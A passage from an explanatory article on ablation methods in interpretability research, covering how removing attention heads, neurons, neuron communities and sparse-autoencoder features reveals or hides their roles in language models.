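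Code can easily fail the first condition. An attention block concatenates the outputs of its heads into one vector, and a matrix then mixes them before the block writes to the residual stream. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after this mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution and leaves most of the target head's in place. (Treating the output coordinates of an MLP block as neurons is a similar mistake.) Huang then zeroed the correct slice, before the mixing, for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

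The main task was to continue a repeated sequence. The model was given four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these right, but it got none right on a comparison task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy on addition was already zero and couldn't fall, so every head would have looked irrelevant. On the repeated sequences, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can change on both tasks.

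Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and measured their effects again on another 100. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average effects were 0.029 nats for the first group and 0.051 for the second. No random set had as large an average effect as the chosen five (p = 0.001 for both comparisons).

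This is less impressive than it sounds, because the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves of the data (correlation 0.974). The top five heads in such a stable ranking will almost always beat five drawn at random. The controls still show that the ranking wasn't a fluke of the first 100 examples and that the five heads stand out even within their own layers.

These results don't show that the heads are specialised for copying. Removing them affected copying only 0.139 nats more than addition, and it worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats even though the model cannot add. Removing random sets of heads often produced a similar gap (p = 0.078), and in a larger run with 500 examples the gap shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and almost everything later in the model could depend on them, so a plausible explanation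 is that removing them disrupts the model generally.

The gap was clear (p = 0.001) in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, so the heads chosen there may be more specialised. Huang used only zero ablation and notes that this choice could have caused some of the damage.

### Single units with very large effects

Some single units are indispensable. The most extreme known cases are "super weights", which Yu and colleagues first described. A super weight is one number in a down-projection matrix, so it links one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream.

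Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the one to six weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for each of five models. In Mistral 7B, zeroing a single weight lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. In OLMo 7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.6 to about 42,000. Yet accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have badly underestimated the damage.

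What these experiments show depends on how researchers choose the weights. Yu and colleagues looked for weights that cause huge spikes in activation. For five other models, Subramanian and colleagues took the two largest weights in the relevant matrices, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. They present this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but they didn't run the spike search on these models. One of the five, Llama 3.1 8B, is also a close relative of Llama 3 8B, which collapsed when they zeroed three listed weights. The null result shows that size is a poor way to pick the weights, but leaves open whether these models have super weights.

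Super weights also show that a large effect can reveal little about a unit's function. In OLMo 1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples, so they seem to play a general role in the model. Earlier work found that such spikes stay roughly constant whatever the input, so replacing a spike with its average would probably do far less harm than setting it to zero.

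Evidence for small sets of neurons with specific functions is more mixed. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer caused most of the drop in a model's emotion score, and that zeroing up to 128 per layer lowered it only slightly further. But this intervention still involved neurons in every layer, and the score measures how far the model's activations point along an emotion direction, not what the model writes. One or two neurons can also account for about half of a model's true/false judgment.

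Altering one unit can have a large effect even when altering a group that includes it has none. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) reports an example from an emotion classifier, where altering one neuron changed the predicted sentiment of a sentence about a horror podcast, but altering it together with two others did not. The example covers only one sentence, but it is consistent with the earlier point that effects can cancel.

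### What a null result for one unit rules out

Suppose the researcher studying verb agreement zeroes one neuron and sees no change in the logit difference. If her code zeroed the right neuron and the logit difference could have changed, she has learned that the model doesn't need this neuron on her prompts. This rules out a large effect unless another unit duplicates it or a later layer compensates for its loss, so the neuron may still contribute to the answer in the intact model.

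The size of the effect she can rule out depends on her precision. Huang's 95% interval for the five heads ran from 0.353 to 0.474 nats, or about 0.06 nats on either side of the midpoint. A null result with that precision would not rule out an effect of 0.06 nats. The result also depends on her choice of prompts. Zhou and colleagues would have found nothing unusual about the bed unit if they had tested it only on pictures of waterfalls.

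A full sweep of single neurons is still the right way to test whether any one neuron in the layer is indispensable for agreement on these prompts. If "are" keeps its lead after each neuron is zeroed, she can say that none is. Zeroing a neuron also cancels any super weight attached to it, so the sweep would reveal a super weight if losing it affected the outcome she measures.

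## Experiments that remove or overwrite groups of neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay "Neural networks are already clean". According to Yavuz, in one of its demonstrations the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". When Goodfire removed an 18-neuron "Lion King" group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

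The comparison with random neurons shows that removing 18 neurons from those layers doesn't always break the model. But the public write-up doesn't report what value Goodfire substituted for the neurons' activations, why the group has 18 neurons, or what happens when only some of them are removed.

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in large models have one main job, and that researchers mistook related meanings for unrelated ones packed together by superposition. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata calls his audit of language models preliminary, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks he defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Hindustan Times'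 *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also worries that a neuron with an obvious meaning could do something quite different in combination with others. If so, researchers would still need to test groups even if they had a good description of every neuron.

### How researchers pick the group

One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which can form about $10^{41}$ groups of 12. Nobody can test them all, so researchers need a rule for choosing which groups to test, and that rule limits what they can find.

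The cheapest rule is to rank neurons by an attribution score. For a neuron with activation $h_k$ and a logit difference $m$, a common score is

$$h_k \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_k}$$

This is a linear estimate of how much $m$ would fall if the neuron were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all neurons. But the slope measures only the effect of tiny changes. In the earlier example of a feature spread over 100 neurons with a threshold, a tiny change to any one neuron has no effect, so all 100 score zero. A backup neuron that is inactive in the normal run also scores zero, because its $h_k$ is zero. Eswar, Seth and colleagues note in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) that researchers rarely test directly whether attribution scores identify causally important neurons.

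A researcher can instead ablate each neuron separately and rank the neurons by the measured effects. This removes the error of the straight-line estimate but requires one run per neuron, and it still ranks neurons by what each does alone. The 100 neurons again score zero, as do both inputs in the max example. Selecting the top neurons from either ranking therefore misses neurons that matter only jointly. It also favours groups whose effects add up, so when a researcher finds that a group's effects add up, her selection rule may be part of the reason.

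Researchers can also group neurons that are important on the same prompts. This can gather neurons that do the same job, but the grouping depends on how often that job comes up in the data. If researchers use scores for individual neurons to decide which ones are important on a prompt, the bias in those scores also affects the group.

Finally, a researcher can use an optimiser to adjust the whole set of units together until the chosen units do the task without the rest. This can find units that matter only in combination. But the optimiser returns only one set that works, and there may be others.

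### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz tried to answer the questions that the Lion King demonstration leaves open. For each question he asked a model, he took the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by attribution score. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

Yavuz first asked Qwen3-0.6B to pick a country's capital from two cities labelled A and B. Zeroing the 12 neurons he had chosen cut the model's margin for the right letter by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each chosen neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing all 12 together. Zeroing the same neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten questions that he had not used to choose them.

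Then he gave the 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had the opposite letter as its answer. The neurons' activations hardly vary between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. So the model relies on these neurons being near their usual level, but there is no sign that they represent "Paris" or even the letter "A".

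Comparing the group with random neurons tests whether it matters more than an arbitrary set. Overwriting the group with its values from other questions, which Yavuz calls a content-matched control, tests whether it carries anything specific to the current question. Without that control, the 12 neurons would have looked like a small circuit for capitals. In the verb-agreement case, a researcher could patch a group in "The parents" with its values from "The teachers" and then with its values from "The parent". If the group carries grammatical number, only the values from "The parent" should lower the score for "are".

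The overdetermined wrong answers described earlier come from Yavuz's other study, which used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and then to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and kept those that a model answered correctly by at least 1 logit. He then patched 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and counted the answer as flipped if the model now scored "Simba" above "Scar".

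| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Size of the smallest flipping subset | Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping subsets | Slope of the additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 | 0.83 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, and a flip usually required fewer than the 12 chosen neurons. For the Lion King chain, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. If Goodfire's group of 18 neurons is similar, removing all of them is one way to change the answer, but some may be unnecessary.

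Patching a single neuron could flip the answer in only 8 of the 28 chains that patching the full group flipped. If Yavuz had patched the 12 neurons one at a time and recorded only which answer the model preferred, he would have seen no change in the other 20. Those results would have been accurate for each neuron, but he would have missed the group's effect. Recording the margin between the answers would have helped, because the effects accumulated gradually as he patched more neurons.

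The slope of 0.8 means that a subset's joint effect is typically about 80% of the sum of its members' individual effects. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted by more than Yavuz's threshold. Suppose that 12 neurons have individual effects totalling 10 logits and a joint effect of 8. Spread evenly over the 66 pairs, the missing 2 logits come to 0.03 per pair. The noise in his measurements was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, so he could easily have missed interactions of that size.

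Overwriting either of the disjoint subsets stops the model from answering "Scar", so the model seems to need both subsets intact to give that answer. If each subset were a separate mechanism that could produce "Scar" by itself, the model would still give the answer after one of them was overwritten.

The number of ways to flip an answer also depends on its margin. If effects add up and all point the same way, two disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. Disjoint flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 chains with a larger margin. Yavuz picked the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight, but a higher rate at smaller margins is what we would expect if effects add up.

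Yavuz also ran a content-matched control on these groups, giving the neurons their values from a different two-step question. This typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, depending on the model, whereas values from the matching simpler question removed 152% to 189%. So about half of the effect may be general disruption. However, the groups were fairly specific to their own chains. When he used a group chosen for one chain to patch another, it typically removed only 9% to 18% of the margin.

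For a similar reason, the word "Simba" is weaker evidence than it looks. All three models failed about half of the original 20 chains, and a typical mistake was to stop at the middle step, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Damaging the later step could therefore produce "Simba" even if the damaged neurons carried no information about Simba. Zeroing neurons adds no new information to the model, yet zeroing a separately chosen group of 12 in Qwen3-1.7B made its answer begin with the middle step in 6 of 11 chains. The Lion King demonstration would be more convincing with a control that set the 18 neurons to their values from a riddle about another film.

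This single-author pilot study covers at most 11 chains per model, and its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in Goodfire's. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt and drew one random group per question. He didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to refute Goodfire's result. As he acknowledges, his selection rules favour neurons that matter individually, so he may have missed groups whose members work only in combination.

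### Communities of neurons

Yavuz and Goodfire both chose a question and looked for neurons that affect the answer. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, started with the neurons instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution scores for the model's top prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into tightly connected "communities".

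To test a community on new prompts, they measured how far an ablation moved the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ is the original distribution over tokens $t$ and $q$ is the distribution after the ablation. It is zero when the two are identical. A community had to pass three tests on a prompt, all within the same set of layers:

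- **Necessity:** zeroing the community gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Layer necessity:** zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers also gives at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the community gives at most 0.2.

The last two tests leave intact a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. The sufficiency test measures what other researchers call faithfulness, which is how much behaviour survives when only the chosen units remain. They call a circuit complete if little behaviour survives when only those units are removed, so a high divergence in the necessity test is a sign of completeness. The layer necessity test checks whether the prediction needs the layers being tested, because any community would look sufficient in layers it doesn't need.

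One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 randomly sampled prompts ending in "an", zeroing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. When Shilov and colleagues kept only the community and four always-on neurons out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The rest of the model was still running, so the ten neurons can replace these six MLP blocks but not the whole model.

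Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the four always-on ones gave a median divergence of 3.15, less than zeroing the six alone. This may be because the other neurons in these layers push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, ablating the attention heads in the circuit did more harm than ablating every head.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the community on 100 prompts where the full community had passed the earlier tests. They kept all other neurons in those layers at zero, except the always-on ones.

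| Community neurons left in place | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing one neuron at a time from the six reveals nothing, even though the layer 14 neuron alone can reduce the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Restoring neurons one at a time would have revealed this neuron immediately, as with the OR gates described earlier.

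Several small combinations of neurons can keep the prediction mostly intact here. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 do fairly well as a pair. So does the layer 14 neuron when paired with any of at least two neurons outside that pair, with a divergence below 0.5. Because the layer 14 pairs share no neuron with the first pair, removing any one neuron leaves at least one pair whole, so removing neurons one at a time should give null results. Yavuz's disjoint subsets did not show this redundancy, because each subset broke the answer, while each pair here preserves it.

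By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A group's total effect doesn't show whether it comes from one member or from several interchangeable ones.

Another community, of nine neurons in nine different layers, determines whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". In a sentence about ten cards in five envelopes, removing these neurons made the model switch from the correct "are" to "is". Researchers have also found small neuron groups for other kinds of subject-verb agreement and for questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. A layer is a convenient group to ablate, but neurons that work together may well be in different layers. If agreement after "The parents" depends on a community like this one, ablating one whole layer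 would remove only one of the nine neurons, and it might have no measurable effect if they are as interchangeable as the six for "an".

It isn't clear how much of a model's behaviour works this way. Communities of at most 128 neurons passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. To see how much of this could be chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. In a comparison built from one million prompts, the shuffled communities passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Arbitrary groups could therefore account for nearly a third of the one-layer figure, perhaps because some still contain one critical neuron.

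The results also depended on how neurons were scored. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave communities that covered less than 3% of prompts, no better than shuffling, and ranking them by gradient alone gave communities that covered 6.3%. Shilov and colleagues also checked the attribution score against neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic by a different method. The 40 neurons with the highest attribution scores included 17 of the 28 known neurons for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

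Small groups of neurons may still matter on the unexplained prompts. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method can miss a mechanism if the data contain too few relevant prompts or the algorithm splits the mechanism's neurons between communities. At each level of detail, the algorithm assigns every neuron to only one community, although a neuron may well take part in several mechanisms. Because they intervened only at the last token, they would miss groups that work across several positions.

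### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the circuit behind a task is unique. They studied connections, or edges, between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so their results don't apply directly to groups of neurons. Their main example was GPT-2 on the two-name task described earlier.

Their search gives each edge a switch and trains the switches. It rewards sets of edges that are small, can do the task with every other edge set to zero, and leave the model unable to do the task when removed. After finding one such set, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

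The two resulting sets, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Each scored the right name higher than the wrong one on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. By a simple calculation, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give. As the researchers found more sets, up to 20, the number of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

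They also found a set of just three edges that does the task. When they excluded any one of the three, the search found another set that worked. Even a very small set of edges can therefore be sufficient for the task without any edge in it being necessary.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the circuits coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become active only when others fail. Their results make this doubtful. With only the edges of A removed, the model preferred the right name 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still had 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in B and some 30,000 others. If B worked alongside A in the intact model, it should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to B, or B works only when most of the other edges are removed.

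The search itself could also explain part of the result, because training thousands of switches may assemble a subnetwork that does the task in a way that the intact model doesn't. The test is also lenient, since a set only has to score the right name above the other one, not reproduce the model's probabilities. The results are strong evidence that many different parts of GPT-2 can do this task in isolation, but much weaker evidence that the whole model normally uses more than one of them.

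## Experiments that remove sparse-autoencoder features

Ablating an SAE feature leaves the neurons' other information in place, unlike ablating a group of neurons. For example, if an SAE has learned a feature for "plural subject", a researcher could remove that feature from a layer without silencing the neurons that help to represent it.

### How to remove one feature

Suppose the researcher studying verb agreement has such an SAE, with a feature that is active on plural subjects. She runs the model on "The parents" as far as her layer, which gives an activation vector $x$. She then takes five steps:

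1. She encodes $x$ to get the activation $f_i$ of every feature.
2. She decodes these to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and keeps the error $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$.
3. She sets the plural feature's activation to zero and decodes again, which gives $\hat{x} - f_i d_i$.
4. She adds the error back and puts the result in place of $x$.
5. She lets the model compute the remaining layers and records the logit difference.

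The vector in step 4 is

$$x' = (\hat{x} - f_i d_i) + \epsilon = x - f_i d_i$$

An experimenter can remove a feature without decoding a second time by subtracting the feature's activation times its decoder direction from the model's activations. The model then computes its later layers from the changed activations, so the experiment measures the feature's total effect.

Suppose the layer has 400 neurons, and the feature's direction has a weight of +0.05 on half of them and −0.05 on the rest. If the feature's activation is 4, removing it lowers 200 neurons by 0.2 and raises the other 200 by 0.2. A neuron at 1.5 might fall to 1.3. No neuron changes much, but the layer's activation vector moves a distance of 4.

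Forgetting to add the error back can distort the result. If the SAE is typically wrong by 0.05 on each neuron, dropping the error moves the vector a distance of 1. That is small compared with an intended change of 4, but for a feature with an activation of 0.5 it would be twice the intended change.

Zero is a more natural replacement value for an SAE feature than for a neuron, because most features are at zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 1 million to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. However, removing a feature has no effect on inputs where it is inactive, so a null result is informative only on inputs where the feature was active.

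### Features whose removal changes the output

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Using pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they estimated the total effect (which the paper calls an indirect effect) of patching each feature from one input to the other. They also treated each reconstruction error as a unit that they could keep or remove. These errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

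Keeping fewer than 100 units with the largest estimated effects, and replacing the others with their averages, was enough to recover most of the model's performance. Removing only a few of the top units left the model unable to do the task, even with every error term in place. So in this model, the error terms cannot produce agreement without the features. The error terms still matter, because removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Some of that disruption may be general damage, though, since removing an error term is a much less targeted intervention than removing a feature.

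For these results, Marks and colleagues tested circuits only from layer 2 onwards. Features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words, so they didn't expect those features to carry over to new sentences. A circuit small enough for a person to read also explains much less of the model's performance. A circuit of 86 units recovered only 21% of it on sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that comes next has to agree with "athlete".

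Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of larger models to predict what each feature does before removing it. They passed the feature's decoder direction through the final normalisation and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token a score for how strongly the feature directly promotes it. They called a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

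They removed 100 semantic features from each layer they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the prompt that activated each feature most strongly. This typically changed the logit of the feature's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. They also removed comparison features that were active at the same position and had directions of similar length, but no coherent set of tokens. Removing these typically changed the logit by only 0.02 to 0.13.

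A feature that has little effect on these logits can still affect which positions the next layer's attention heads read from. Each head selects these positions by comparing a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect a particular head's queries or keys, then removed them. This changed the head's attention more than removing matched comparison features did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 for queries and 9 to 37 for keys. In the Gemma models, semantic features were less likely than others to have high attention scores, so a test based only on promoted tokens could miss many of the features that direct attention.

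The factors of several hundred probably reflect the comparison features' very small effects more than any large effect of the chosen ones. The attention test also measured effects only as far as the next layer, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer changed.

The best-known demonstrations overwrite features with extreme values instead of removing them. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set a feature for errors in code to −5 times its maximum, the model was given a faulty program and predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. These experiments show that later layers can respond to a feature's direction, but not how much the model normally relies on the feature. The feature never takes such extreme values on its own, and it can't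 be negative if it passes through a ReLU.

### Absorption into a more specific feature

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of various words. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. One feature of an SAE in layer 3 seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short".

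Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Removing that feature had a much larger effect on the answer than removing any other. To find out why, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that distinguishes words starting with S. The "short" feature's direction is only slightly aligned with the probe's, about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes about as much of the first-letter information. When they took the probe's direction out of the "short" feature, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

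Ablating the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" would therefore have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

SAE training favors absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", orthogonal and each of length 1. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation vector is $u + v$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both to be active, which adds 2 to the penalty. If the "short" feature instead has direction $u + v$, the SAE can reconstruct the vector equally well with the "starts with S" feature off whenever "short" appears, which adds only 1. If training forces every feature direction to have length 1, the single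 feature needs an activation of about 1.41, which still adds less than 2 to the penalty.

Absorption can also be partial. If the "short" feature has the direction $v + \delta u$, the general feature's activation on "short" falls from 1 to $1 - \delta$, and the average penalty is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is how often the two properties occur together and $p_{\text{general}}$ is how often the general one occurs alone. If these frequencies are 5% and 20%, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the two properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

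When absorption is partial, ablating the general feature has a misleadingly small effect instead of none. In a version of the toy experiment where the strength of the general property varied, the feature's activation was 1.00 when the property occurred alone but only 0.22 when the specific property was also present. Ablating the feature when both were present would remove about a fifth of what it should.

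An ablation can also produce a null result because of the token position where it is applied. After layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has moved the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Removing any feature at the word therefore has little effect after that layer, however good the SAE is.

### Split, combined and missing features

Even without absorption, an SAE may split one concept across several features. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with two features for the letter L, one for words that start with a capital L and one for words that start with a lower-case l. Usually only one of them is active on a given word. If a researcher's prompts are evenly divided between the two kinds of words, ablating one feature has about half the average effect of ablating both.

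*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which one feature combines several concepts. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. The larger SAE has no "blue" feature to remove. Ablating its "blue square" feature also removes "square", and does not affect blue circles or blue triangles.

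Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE features are basic units by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features from GPT-2 small, and the second reconstructed each of their directions using about four of its own 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results show that many features are not basic units, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it doesn't provide a complete list of smaller ones.

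The SAE may also lack the feature altogether. Leask and colleagues compared a 768-feature SAE with a 1,536-feature one, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. For 657 of the larger SAE's features, the smaller SAE had none that pointed in a similar direction (the cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.7). One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, mean squared error rose by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and by 0.29 for the larger one. Some of the information about "make sure" is therefore in the smaller SAE's error term. A researcher who uses the smaller SAE and correctly adds the error back will leave that information in the model whichever features she removes.

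Much larger dictionaries have this problem too. Templeton and colleagues say that even their dictionary of 34 million features is incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. They report only that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the errors could have contained up to 35%.

Some concepts may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle. An SAE could cover a circle with overlapping features, each covering a short arc. Suppose twelve features point in directions 30 degrees apart and Tuesday lies midway between two of them, so each of the two has an activation of about 0.52. Removing one leaves a vector about half as long that points 15 degrees away from Tuesday. Tuesday is still the closest day, because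 the days are about 51 degrees apart. If later layers depend only on the angle, the model will give the same answer even though the removed feature supplied half of the vector.

### Features with a clear meaning and no measurable effect

In all these cases, the model uses the concept but the test fails to detect it. A model may also not use the feature. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages, where they knew what a model has to keep track of. In one language, arithmetic expressions put the operator first, so a model has to track how many more expressions it needs to complete the sequence. They found an SAE feature that was active exactly when the model needed one more expression.

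They then fixed this feature at zero, at its largest value or at minus its largest value while the model completed a sequence. In the four examples they show, the model needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and it produced the right number every time. Setting the feature to zero did remove activity that would otherwise have occurred, since every sequence passes through the point where one expression is left. In a simplified version of English, they tried ten values for a feature that responds to adjectives and saw no effect on the output's parts of speech or grammar.

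Menon and colleagues conclude that SAE features correlated with a concept rarely affect the output. Their evidence comes from features picked for matching a concept, so it doesn't show how often SAE features in general affect the output. It also doesn't distinguish features that the model doesn't use from features that others duplicate. They ran the model on the reconstruction without adding the error back, so the count can't have remained in the error term. But other features could have encoded it, or the second layer could have recomputed it from the operators and digits. Removing features in groups would have helped distinguish these explanations.

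A clear description of a feature is weak evidence that a model uses it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe when each feature was active, then tested how well the description predicted which tokens activated it. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, especially in the larger models. The SAEs' reconstruction scores were often similar too.

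A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input token. An SAE can therefore find features for particular words, which are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, the descriptions of its features did little better than chance.

Features from the random copies, however, mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The study therefore doesn't show that features from trained models are artefacts. But a researcher who chooses features by how well she can describe them may end up with many that reflect the input and have little to do with what the model computes from it.

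### Removing families of features and changing the dictionary

Defenders of SAEs can reply that many of these null results, like those for neurons, come from removing one feature at a time, and that if a concept is split over several features, a researcher should remove them all together. Marks and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. A person then reviewed the features with the largest estimated effects and chose those unrelated to profession. Removing these features together cut the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance, and raised the match with profession to 88.5%.

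Families don't solve absorption, though. To measure its frequency, Chanin and colleagues first collected all the features that clearly helped to identify a letter, such as the two for L. They counted a word as a case of absorption only if every feature in this family was inactive on it, the probe still detected the letter, and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Removing the entire family has no effect on those words. The true rate is probably higher, because this method misses cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature is weakly active.

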